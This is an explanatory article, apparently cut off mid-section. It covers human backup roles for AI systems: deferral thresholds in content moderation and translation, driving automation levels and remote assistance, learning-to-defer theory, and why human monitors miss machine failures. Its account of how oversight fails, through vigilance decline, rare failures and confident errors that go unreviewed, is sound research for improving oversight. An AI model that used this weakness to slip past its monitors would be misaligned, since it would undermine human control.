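# People as backup for AI systems, and why expecting autonomy can make their work worse

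## How a person serves as backup to a machine

Many AI systems do a task on their own most of the time and rely on a person for the rest. Software on a social media platform deletes some posts and sends others to a reviewer. A car steers itself along a motorway until the lane markings run out and the driver takes the wheel. A person in this *backup role* acts only when the machine passes on a case or the person notices a failure.

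Organisations often assign a person to back up a machine as a safety measure. Critics suspect that this can backfire, and that people who believe the machine is autonomous sometimes do worse than people working without a machine. Whether the critics are right depends on how the person becomes involved and what the result is compared with.

The usual term for this arrangement, "human in the loop", covers different roles. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* applies it both to someone who prompts a chatbot and to someone who takes over from an AI agent to type in payment details. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) follows a narrower usage, in which people "in" the loop take part in the system's operating cycle, while people "on" the loop supervise it and intervene only when necessary.

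Backup work is more usefully divided by whether the machine or the person detects the difficulty. In *deferral*, the machine passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. In *monitoring*, the machine keeps acting, and a person is responsible for noticing its failures and stepping in. A reviewer who opens a deferred post already knows that the software had trouble with it, but someone who monitors may get no such hint and has to pick out one failure from a long run of correct behaviour.

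### A post that may be bullying

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how software handles a Facebook post, such as one that insults someone by name. A model predicts whether the post breaks a given rule, and a separate enforcement system acts on the prediction by deleting the post, demoting it or sending it to a review team. People often review possible bullying, because the same words can be an attack or a joke between friends. According to Meta's *How review teams work* (2024), such a post goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who work through a queue and can escalate a hard case to specialists. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) says that software ranks this queue, putting posts related to terrorism and suicide near the front, along with rule-breaking posts that are spreading fast.

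Whether the machine deletes a video or sends it to a reviewer depends on a *confidence score*, the machine's estimate of the probability that its output is right. According to TikTok's *Content moderation*, the software removes a video by itself when its confidence of a violation is high, and can otherwise pass a suspect video to the safety team. The *threshold* is the confidence score below which a case goes to a person.

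Platforms rarely publish their thresholds, but Codemia's *Content Moderation and Safety* gives some in a teaching example. The software deletes a post if the estimated probability of a violation is above 0.95, leaves it up if the probability is below 0.30, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. Deleting a post therefore requires more certainty (95%) than leaving it up (70%). A post that scores 0.29 stays up, and no reviewer sees it unless a user complains, although 29 in every 100 such posts break the rules if the scores are accurate.

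Whether that condition holds depends on *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, outputs with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In the same Codemia example, raw scores between 0.50 and 0.70 were about 26 percentage points too high, so a post with a score of 0.60 had roughly a one-in-three chance of being a violation. One can correct this by comparing scores with the true answers on a sample and adjusting the scale. But even good calibration describes groups of cases, and a threshold that sorts by confidence can still miss individual errors. If the model misreads a joke as an attack with 98% confidence, the post is removed without the reviewer seeing it.

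### A sentence in a manual

Translation firms can use the same design. Suppose a manufacturer wants a German manual translated into English. A translation system drafts every sentence, and a second model scores each draft against the German original, without a human translation to compare it with. This scoring is called *quality estimation*. The firm sets a threshold of 0.80. A garbled sentence about a pressure valve scores 0.62 and goes to a translator for *post-editing*, which means correcting the draft instead of translating from scratch. A sentence that scores 0.91 goes straight into the manual.

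Suppose the second sentence should have read "do not open the valve under pressure", but the draft omits "not". The sentence is still fluent English, and nearly every word is right. Quality estimation may well catch the error, but if it doesn't, nobody later in the process is responsible for checking the sentence. The manual will then be dangerous even if the translator handles every sentence in the queue flawlessly.

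Translation differs from moderation in two ways. Quality estimation scores often rate the quality of a translation, not the probability that it is right, so the firm has to check samples to learn what 0.80 means in practice. The translator also starts from the machine's draft, while the Facebook reviewer starts from the user's post. The draft saves typing, but it shows the translator the machine's interpretation of the sentence before they have formed their own. A plausible draft can therefore lead to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself.

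### Roadworks, at three levels of automation

Driving has the most developed vocabulary for backup roles. Most regulators borrow their terms from SAE International, an engineering body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. The levels are better read as describing who drives and who must respond when the system can't go on, for example on a motorway where a road crew has covered the lane markings and set out cones. People often read them instead as a ranking of how clever the car is.

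At **Level 2**, called *partial automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise throughout. The lane-keeping software may lose the markings and warn the driver, or it may follow a stray line towards the cones without warning. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, states that they may fail to recognise some conditions and leaves responsibility with the driver at all times. The car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn an inattentive driver, then stop if the driver does nothing. The regulation notes that this equipment detects physical signs and cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about something else.

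According to the regulation's introduction, the better the system, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". That confusion is an *expectation of autonomy*, the belief that the system will handle the task, including its difficult moments, without the person. Current cars make this an easy mistake. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system that can drive through a city from starting point to destination but is still Level 2.

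At **Level 3**, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person may stop watching the road. Under the SAE definition, reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute, the driver must still be ready to respond to a request to intervene. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the sequence for automated lane keeping, which can operate at speeds up to 130 km/h. When the car meets an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" and shuts off any film or game on its own displays. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to reduce the danger without the driver's help.

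So Level 3 is a demanding form of deferral. The driver has to take over the whole task while the car is moving, possibly after half an hour of doing something else, whereas a post sent to a Facebook reviewer can wait. China has responded with a mandatory national standard, planned to start on 1 July 2027, that will require Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*).

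At **Level 4**, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and nobody in the car has to respond when something goes wrong. The car must reach a safe state by itself. Driverless taxis operate at this level. Some firms add *remote assistance*, which lets the vehicle contact a distant worker for help with a situation it cannot resolve.

| SAE level | Who does the driving | Who must respond at the system's limit | Form of backup |
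|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System steers and controls speed, driver supervises | Driver, at once, with or without a warning | Monitoring |
| 3 | System, under set conditions | Driver, on request; the system acts if the driver does not | Deferral of the whole task |
| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | Deferral of single questions, if the operator offers it |

### A driverless car that asks which lane is closed

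Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a Waymo taxi that comes to a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones and sends a remote worker a question about which lane they close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind both. The worker then marks the closed lane, tells the car to use a particular lane, or, in the hardest cases, draws a path. Meanwhile, the car's software continues to control whether it drives or waits, and can reject the worker's answer. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that advice arrives within seconds on average, and that the car resolves most of its questions before a worker replies.

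Other operators set different limits on what remote staff can do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows its remote staff to give only information and advice, and designs the truck to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers. Tesla's letter to the same senator describes a role closer to driving, in which remote staff can, as a last resort, steer a stuck car directly at no more than 10 mph. These are the companies' own accounts, and people disagree about what to call the job. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that even Waymo's helpers are "remote human drivers in a very real sense", though not full remote operators (Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*).

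Waymo's backup workers wait in a pool, answer one question from a car and return to the pool. They do not watch the cars, so if a car misreads a scene and sends no request, no worker is looking. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) presents this as the lesson of a shooting, where someone other than the car might have to initiate urgent help.

### Why organisations choose the arrangement

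The obvious reason to use people as backup is to save money. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, whereas a conventional taxi firm needs a driver in each car. Content reviewers' time is also scarce. Meta found that its reviewers had been spending too much time on mild or plainly harmless posts, so it now directs them to the most harmful ones.

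A machine can handle most of a task long before it can handle all of it, so a person also covers the rare cases while engineers work on them. Those cases change as the engineers make progress. In 2022 about 90% of remote requests at Motional, another driverless-car firm, concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by early 2026 that share had fallen to about 6%, according to Motional's letter to Markey. So the backup's job can become a different job within a few years, even though its title stays the same.

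The law is a third reason to have a person as backup. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people, and Article 14 of its AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Chiodo and colleagues object that neither takes much account of how differently setups that involve a person can work. Not every law requires a person. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament that the EU's Digital Services Act allows automated moderation, provided that platforms are open about it and users can challenge decisions.

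Having a person as backup also means there is someone to hold responsible, which can be a bad reason for having one. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a faulty machine and so help to keep it in service. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). The international motoring federation welcomed them but warned that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

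### What "worse" has to mean

A backup arrangement can be compared with people working unaided, with the machine working alone, or with both. The *unaided baseline* is how well the same kind of people do the whole task without the machine. Suppose that reviewers alone judge 85 posts in 100 correctly, the software alone judges 92, and the two together judge 89. The human backup looks harmful if the team is compared only with the software, which would make better decisions alone, even though the reviewers do better with the software than without it. People would be doing worse with the machine than without it only if the team scored below 85.

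Published comparisons often leave out the performance of the machine alone, the person alone, or the two together. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that new AI systems caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That compares the machine with people but doesn't measure how well they work together. China's new standard likewise uses an unaided driver as its baseline, requiring an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver. This baseline is strict, since real drivers are not always attentive.

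Comparisons with an unaided driver can also give opposite results depending on which part of the task they measure. A driver who has been supervising the system may brake later for a stopped truck than one who has been steering all along. Over a year, the supervised car could still have fewer crashes if the system prevents enough of the ordinary ones.

The claim under test is that people in a backup role who expect the system to handle the task without them, including its difficult moments, can perform worse than similar people doing the task with no system at all. The claim covers some conditions, not every backup role. It also requires that the expectation cause the worse performance, which could have other causes. People might do badly as backups because they are bored or out of practice, whatever they believe about the machine. They might also show *complacency*, checking the system less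 often than its failure rate warrants, even after being told that it needs supervision.

The cleanest experiment would compare three groups facing the same hazards: one working unaided, one using a system described as needing supervision, and one using the same system described as autonomous. If the "autonomous" group does worse than the "needs supervision" group, expectations matter. The full claim holds only if the "autonomous" group also does worse than the unaided group.

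## When a backup should help: the arithmetic

How well a person must perform for a backup to help is partly a matter of arithmetic, much of which was worked out before the systems described so far existed. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a human review carries a loss of c, a number between 0 and 1. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, using that answer gives an expected loss of 1 − p. Passing the case to a person gives a loss of c, so it is the better choice when p is below 1 − c. If the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from an error, the threshold is 0.90. If it falls to a hundredth, the threshold rises to 0.99 and more cases go to people.

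The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Codemia's thresholds of 0.95 for deleting a post and 0.30 for leaving it up make sense if preventing a wrongful deletion is worth 20 reviews and preventing a missed violation is worth 3.3. A platform that adopts them is implicitly treating a wrongful deletion as six times as bad as a missed violation.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. The rule also uses the single number c to represent everything that happens after a rejection. That number is the same for every case and has to cover the reviewer's pay, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes.

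### Bringing in the person's accuracy

Reviewers are better at some cases than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma and does badly on a rare form without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor because the model's confidence is low. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should decide.

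Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the model to reduce the whole system's errors, whether the model or the person makes the decision. They proved that the older approach is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They also considered fairness: if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should hand the doctor fewer cases from that group. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers.

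Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the fewest errors occur when the machine passes a case to the person whenever the person's chance of being right on it, h, is greater than the machine's, m. This rule does not account for the person's time.

Mozannar and Sontag also found a practical way to train such a system. Software can't easily minimise a raw count of errors, so researchers minimise a smoother formula instead. Their formula leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model, even when there are more than two possible answers. It treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and rewards that answer in training whenever the person got the example right.

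Training the two parts together matters most when the model is simple. In one illustration, a person classifies one group of cases perfectly. A simple model trained by itself on that group and a second one fits neither. If training takes the person into account, it can focus on the second group.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, include the cost of deferring, c. They studied a model that can defer to another that uses more compute, but the same algebra applies when the backup is a person. The model should pass a case on when h − m is greater than c. If the person is always right, h is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. If the person is right equally often on every kind of case, a simple confidence threshold is still the best rule, but the threshold is lower. A confidence threshold can fail when h varies from case to case.

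### When confidence is a poor guide to who should decide

A machine's low confidence suggests that it may be wrong, but a person might get the same case wrong too. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence thresholds can do badly when the second decision-maker is a specialist, good at some cases and poor at the rest. Thresholds can also waste reviews on cases that nobody can judge better than chance, such as a post whose meaning is unclear even to its readers. They can fail, too, when the world changes after training and the confidence scores no longer match the machine's accuracy.

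*Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system can be good at finding errors but bad at fixing them. The backup was a second model instead of a person, and the task was to judge how Slovenian news articles portray people and organisations. The first model's confidence was a good guide to its errors. It was wrong on 42% of its 216 least confident answers, compared with 20% overall. But replacing those 216 answers with the second model's corrected 24 errors and spoiled 59 right answers, so accuracy on these cases fell from 58% to 42%. A language model that saw the first model's answers corrected 11 errors and spoiled 9 right answers.

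Raising the threshold does not always improve accuracy. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves that a higher threshold is guaranteed to leave the remaining decisions at least as accurate only if no band of confidence scores is more accurate than the cases above it. That condition held fairly well when the uncertainty came from a lack of data, such as a new customer with no history, but failed when behaviour changed over time. In a test on film ratings, a score based on the number of past ratings violated the condition as often as random selection did.

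The obvious remedy is to estimate the person's accuracy too, but this is hard. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) tested Mozannar and Sontag's method with a simulated expert and found that, for 39% of test images, the implied probability that the expert was right exceeded 100%. They devised a version that keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% and is better calibrated.

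People are often useful because they know things the machine doesn't, as when a doctor has treated a patient for years. This also makes it harder to decide which cases they should handle. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove that the software assigning the cases must be able to identify where the person is better and where the machine is, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the software can't observe.

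Ordinary workplaces also don't collect the data that learning to defer requires, which is a human answer for every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because the model found them difficult, and never see the other 95%. Learning to defer also assigns each case separately, so it would send the entire queue to an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything.

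### A worked example of deferral

Suppose a machine sorts 10,000 items. It is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 98% of those right. It would score only 60% on the other 1,000, so it passes them to a person, who scores 75%. People working without the machine score 92% on all 10,000 items. Assume they also score 75% on the difficult 1,000, so that working as a backup makes people neither better nor worse.

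| Who decides | Right among the 9,000 confident items | Right among the 1,000 difficult items | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 8,450 | 750 | 92.0% |
| Machine alone | 8,820 | 600 | 94.2% |
| Machine, with a person on deferred items | 8,820 | 750 | 95.7% |

The person adds 150 right answers over 1,000 reviews. In the rule above, h − m therefore averages 0.15, so the reviews are worth having if each costs less than 15% as much as an error.

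The person can do a good deal worse before the arrangement becomes harmful, and how much worse depends on the comparison. The team does worse than the machine alone if the person scores below 60% on the deferred items. It does worse than unaided people only if the person scores below 38%, because the machine already gets 8,820 items right and the team needs just 380 more to match them. If every item is a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who tossed a coin would score about 50%. The team would then score 93.2%, which is worse than the machine alone but still better than unaided people.

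A company can tell which side of these limits its team falls on only by measuring how well the reviewers do on the cases they actually receive. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for assessing AI agents before deployment, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption.

The machine makes 580 errors on its own. Of these, 400 are among the deferred items, where the person can fix them. The machine has high confidence in its answers on the other 180, so no one reviews them. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore raise overall accuracy only to 98.2%.

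Sending the confident items to the reviewer as well would not solve this. The machine gets 98% of those items right, while people get about 94%, so overall accuracy would drop back to 92% if people decided all of them.

The share of errors that slip through in this way is easy to calculate if you have the true answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' output, reports what share of each grader's errors were made with at least 90% confidence. A low share is good only if the grader is often confident, because a grader that is rarely confident makes few confident errors but leaves most of the work to someone else.

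Confident errors can make up a large share of a system's errors. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, built a system that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into diagnostic categories. It accepts an answer only if confidence is high, the symptoms in the note support the category and the language raises no warning. On 5,000 notes, 71.5% of all its answers were right. It accepted 72.3% of its answers, and 84.4% of those were right, so about 40% of its errors were in answers it had accepted.

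Those percentages imply about 1,425 errors. Roughly 861 would go to a clinician and 564 would not, so about 40% of the errors passed all three checks. The deferral was well targeted, since the system was right on only about 38% of the notes it set aside, and a clinician could easily do better. But the study didn't have clinicians review the notes, so we don't know how much they would help.

### A worked example of monitoring

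A monitor has to find the machine's failures as well as deal with them. Let f be the machine's failure rate, e the rate at which unaided people make the same kind of error, and d the share of failures that the monitor catches in time. Failures get through at a rate of f(1 − d), so the team does worse than unaided people when f(1 − d) is greater than e.

In 10,000 traffic situations that need a response, the machine gets 100 wrong if f is 1%, and an unaided driver gets 20 wrong if e is 0.2%. The monitor must catch at least 80 of the machine's 100 failures for the team to match the unaided driver. At a catch rate of 70%, 30 failures get through, and the team makes 50% more errors than the unaided driver.

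If the machine fails less often than unaided people, missed failures can't make the team do worse than people alone, even if the monitor catches none of them. The danger comes from machines that are reliable enough to seem autonomous but still fail more often than the people they replace. A machine that handles 99% of situations correctly fits that description here.

Improving the machine reduces the share of failures the monitor needs to catch. If f falls to 0.5%, that share is only 60%. But if the monitor's catch rate also falls from 80% to 60%, perhaps because failures have become rarer, that drop cancels out the whole improvement.

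The formula so far assumes that the monitor steps in only when something is wrong. Real monitors also brake for shadows and take the wheel from a car that was about to do the right thing. Suppose the monitor intervenes needlessly in 1% of the 9,900 situations the machine handles correctly. That is 99 needless interventions, more than the 80 useful ones. If one in ten of the needless interventions causes an error, they add about 10 errors. The monitor can then miss only 10 failures, so the required catch rate rises from 80% to 90%. If one in five causes an error, the required rate is about 100%.

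*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives the general version of this calculation. It compares a person with an automatic system at detecting failures, based on the chances of a miss and of a false alarm, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how common failures are. This is close to signal detection theory, which describes how an observer separates a real signal from noise. Someone who becomes quicker to intervene usually catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to the oversight of AI systems and adds that the monitor can succeed only if the evidence of a problem is visible and arrives in time.

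Unnecessary overruling can greatly reduce accuracy. In a lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy scored 76%. They were taking advice and making every decision, which is a different job from monitoring, but by departing from the model's answers they lost far more right answers than they gained.

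Adding an alarm may not solve the monitor's problem, even if it makes monitoring more like deferral. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic alarm in a cockpit or control room as two noisy detectors whose errors partly overlap. Alarms were usually set to perform as well as possible by themselves. In their analysis, this did not give the best performance for the alarm and the person together, because the best setting also depends on the person's workload and strategy for checking. The overlap matters too, because if fog hides an obstacle from both the car's sensors and the driver, the driver's catch rate will be lowest where the car most needs help.

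### Why monitoring is the riskier arrangement

The two examples suggest that monitoring can fall below the unaided baseline more easily than deferral can. The difference comes partly from the roles and partly from the machines' error rates. The sorting machine makes fewer errors than unaided people, while the driving machine makes five times as many.

With deferral, an organisation can let the machine keep only the cases it handles at least as well as people do. The team then does worse than a person working alone only if the person makes enough extra mistakes on the remaining cases to cancel the machine's lead. In the sorting example, the machine gets 8,820 of its cases right and a person would get 8,450, so the lead is 370. To cancel it, the person would have to get wrong about half of the 750 difficult items they would get right unaided.

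A monitored machine acts on every case, including those where a person would have done better. The driver supervising it can recover that loss only by noticing each failure in time. Even a driver as skilled as ever can fall below the baseline by looking away for a few seconds.

Deferral loses its advantage if the machine keeps cases it should pass to a person. Suppose the sorting machine is overconfident and gets 93% of its 9,000 items right instead of 98%. The reviewer performs as well as before, getting 75% of the deferred items right, but the team's accuracy falls to 91.2%, slightly below that of unaided people.

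### If the person's accuracy changes

The calculations above treat the reviewer's 75% and the monitor's 80% as fixed. An organisation estimating such figures would probably test people doing the whole task and assume they would be equally accurate when acting as backups. The rest of the evidence tests that assumption, which could easily be false. A reviewer might take more care over an item they know is difficult, or less care because they trust the machine.

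Some researchers have begun to drop a related assumption, that the person's accuracy stays the same throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of cancer-free images in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also found nine people who passed the attention checks while labelling simple pictures, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

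Such changes matter even when the average stays the same. Suppose the reviewer in the sorting example gets 95% of the first 500 deferred items right and 55% of the last 500. The average is still 75% and the team still scores 95.7%. But on the last 500, the tired reviewer does worse than the machine, which would get 60% right. If the machine handled those items, the team would get 25 more right with half the reviewing.

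*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of switch. Its simulated person improves during a short warm-up, reaches a peak and then declines along an S-shaped curve as the workload grows. In one set of tests, the simulated people's accuracy started between 70% and 90% and fell towards 40% to 50%. Each case passed to the person adds to the workload and makes them less useful later, so the software learns when to ask for a review within a fixed limit. On every image collection tested, it beat methods that assume the person's accuracy stays constant.

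Mou and colleagues don't assume a particular curve. Their rule still compares h with m, but h now depends on time, and the software updates its estimate of the person's accuracy by checking whether their recent answers were right. When they used the accuracy curves of three real picture labellers, the team's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the labellers' actual answers, though the sample for one labeller was too small to be sure. For chest X-rays, they used a simulated radiologist and exaggerated the decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so those gains are weak evidence of what would happen in a real hospital.

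These models make the arithmetic more realistic, but the decline they describe is mostly the wrong kind for testing the critics' claim. Zhang and colleagues assume that people tire only from the cases they handle. In their model, a person who has sat beside the machine for three hours without receiving a case is just as accurate as at the start of the shift.

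## Why the backup role may weaken performance: the main explanations

Psychologists have long suspected that three hours of waiting can itself make people worse at stepping in. The best-known version of this argument is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. She argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

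### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at it. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires practice. Experienced operators can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while novices overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Operators who have spent years watching the automation lose their timing and may become novices again. They may also be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Yet they usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

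Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't get that time.

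Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even highly motivated people can't monitor a system attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Monitoring is also difficult because organisations often install a computer to make better or faster decisions than the operator can. The operator then can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

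The most successful systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "[o]versight degrades the overseer", extending the argument to people who supervise AI agents.

The experiments Bainbridge cited had more mixed results than her conclusion suggests. In one, people performed better by hand when they controlled a single variable, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload. Those operators were checking too much, so complacency can't explain the result.

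Her argument also combines several mechanisms that later researchers have studied separately. *Attention and automation*, by Young and Stanton, lists effort, awareness of the situation, trust, vigilance and mental workload among the competing explanations, and calls the theory muddied. Telling the mechanisms apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Attention that fades

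The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied radar operators during the Second World War. In his clock test, volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank dial and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps as the session went on. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and *The Sustained Attention Paradox* describes it as one of the most robust findings in attention research. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, the demands of the task affect how soon the decline begins and how large it is, so half an hour isn't a fixed limit.

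Psychologists disagree about why performance declines during monitoring. Overload theories hold that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can replenish them. Underload theories hold that watching demands so little that people respond automatically and their minds drift. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decline, which supports the overload theories. People monitoring a system need rest if the overload theories are right, but may need more to do if the underload theories are.

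Either way, performance should depend on how long the person has been watching. A monitor who has just started should do well, and a break should help. But fading attention doesn't by itself explain why a monitor would do worse than an unaided person, since someone driving by hand on an empty motorway also gets bored. Bainbridge's partial answer was that people controlling a process by hand notice changes in whatever they have to look at to control it. They may be just as bad as monitors at noticing anything else.

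### Failures that are rare

People also miss things because those things are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in 50% of the images, but 30% of the time when it was present in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

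A signal in Mackworth's test was gone within moments, but a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Eye-tracking shows that people often never look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do look.

An effect of this size could matter a great deal in the earlier driving example, where the monitor had to catch 80% of the machine's failures to match an unaided driver. A monitor who missed 30% would do worse than the unaided driver, and one who missed 7% would do much better. These figures show only what such an effect could do, because searching a still image is different from supervising a car.

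Automation can create the rarity. An unaided driver brakes for every slow truck, but a supervising driver brakes only for the few the car misses. Deferral has the opposite effect. In the earlier sorting example, the machine would have got 40% of the deferred items wrong, so a reviewer who checked its answers to them would often find mistakes. If rarity is the problem, people should catch a larger share of failures when failures are more common, even if the session is no shorter.

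A recent experiment suggests that the effects of rarity and fading attention may be hard to separate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the 10% group. People may therefore miss rare targets largely because looking for them is boring. But the study relied on self-reported mind wandering, and a reliable machine fails much less often than the T appeared, even in the 10% group.

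### Losing track and losing practice

A driver who has been reading may be wide awake when the car signals them to take over, but still not know that there is a motorcycle alongside. Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*. The loss should be greatest just after a takeover and shrink as the driver looks around.

Time to look around won't help a driver who has forgotten how to control a skid, but practice should. Lost skill should impair performance even when the machine is switched off. Skills fade slowly, so their loss can't explain why participants do badly in the first hour of an experiment.

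Lost skill can also distort the unaided baseline. If a company tests its backup workers today with and without the machine, the loss will affect both results, so comparing them won't reveal it. To measure the loss, the company needs earlier results from the same people, or results from similar people who never stopped practising. Researchers studying colonoscopy have compared doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI.

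### Cases that are hard for people too

Backup workers sometimes seem to have become worse when they are only getting harder items. In the sorting example, people got 92% of all items right but only 75% of those the machine found difficult. A manager who tested reviewers on an ordinary mix of items and then saw them score 75% on the deferred ones might wrongly conclude that they had become careless. To check, the manager could give the deferred items to people working unaided and see whether they make the same mistakes.

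Shared errors make people perform worse if they treat a matching answer from the machine as independent confirmation, a mistake economists call *correlation neglect*. If a doctor and software both rely on the same blurred scan, both can reach the same wrong answer. A doctor who would have ordered another scan may then decide not to, because the software's answer seems to confirm the diagnosis.

### Effort that seems wasted

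People may also put in less effort because a good machine makes their effort less useful. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled a worker and an AI that help an employer choose a project. The AI discovers what the projects are worth with probability E. The worker discovers this with probability e, which they choose, but a higher e takes more effort, which the worker would rather avoid.

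If the AI has the final say, the worker's discovery matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The worker increases their effort until the burden of a little more equals (1 − E)b, where b is what their favourite project is worth to them. The worker therefore puts in less effort when the AI is better.

Workers try harder if they have the final say, because they can then choose their favourite project over the AI's. They now increase their effort until the cost of a little more equals (1 − βE)b, where β is how much the AI's choice is worth to the worker as a fraction of what their favourite is worth. In a simple version of the model, the cost of effort is e²/2 and b is 1. If E is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the worker's effort is 0.2 when the AI has the final say and 0.6 when the worker does.

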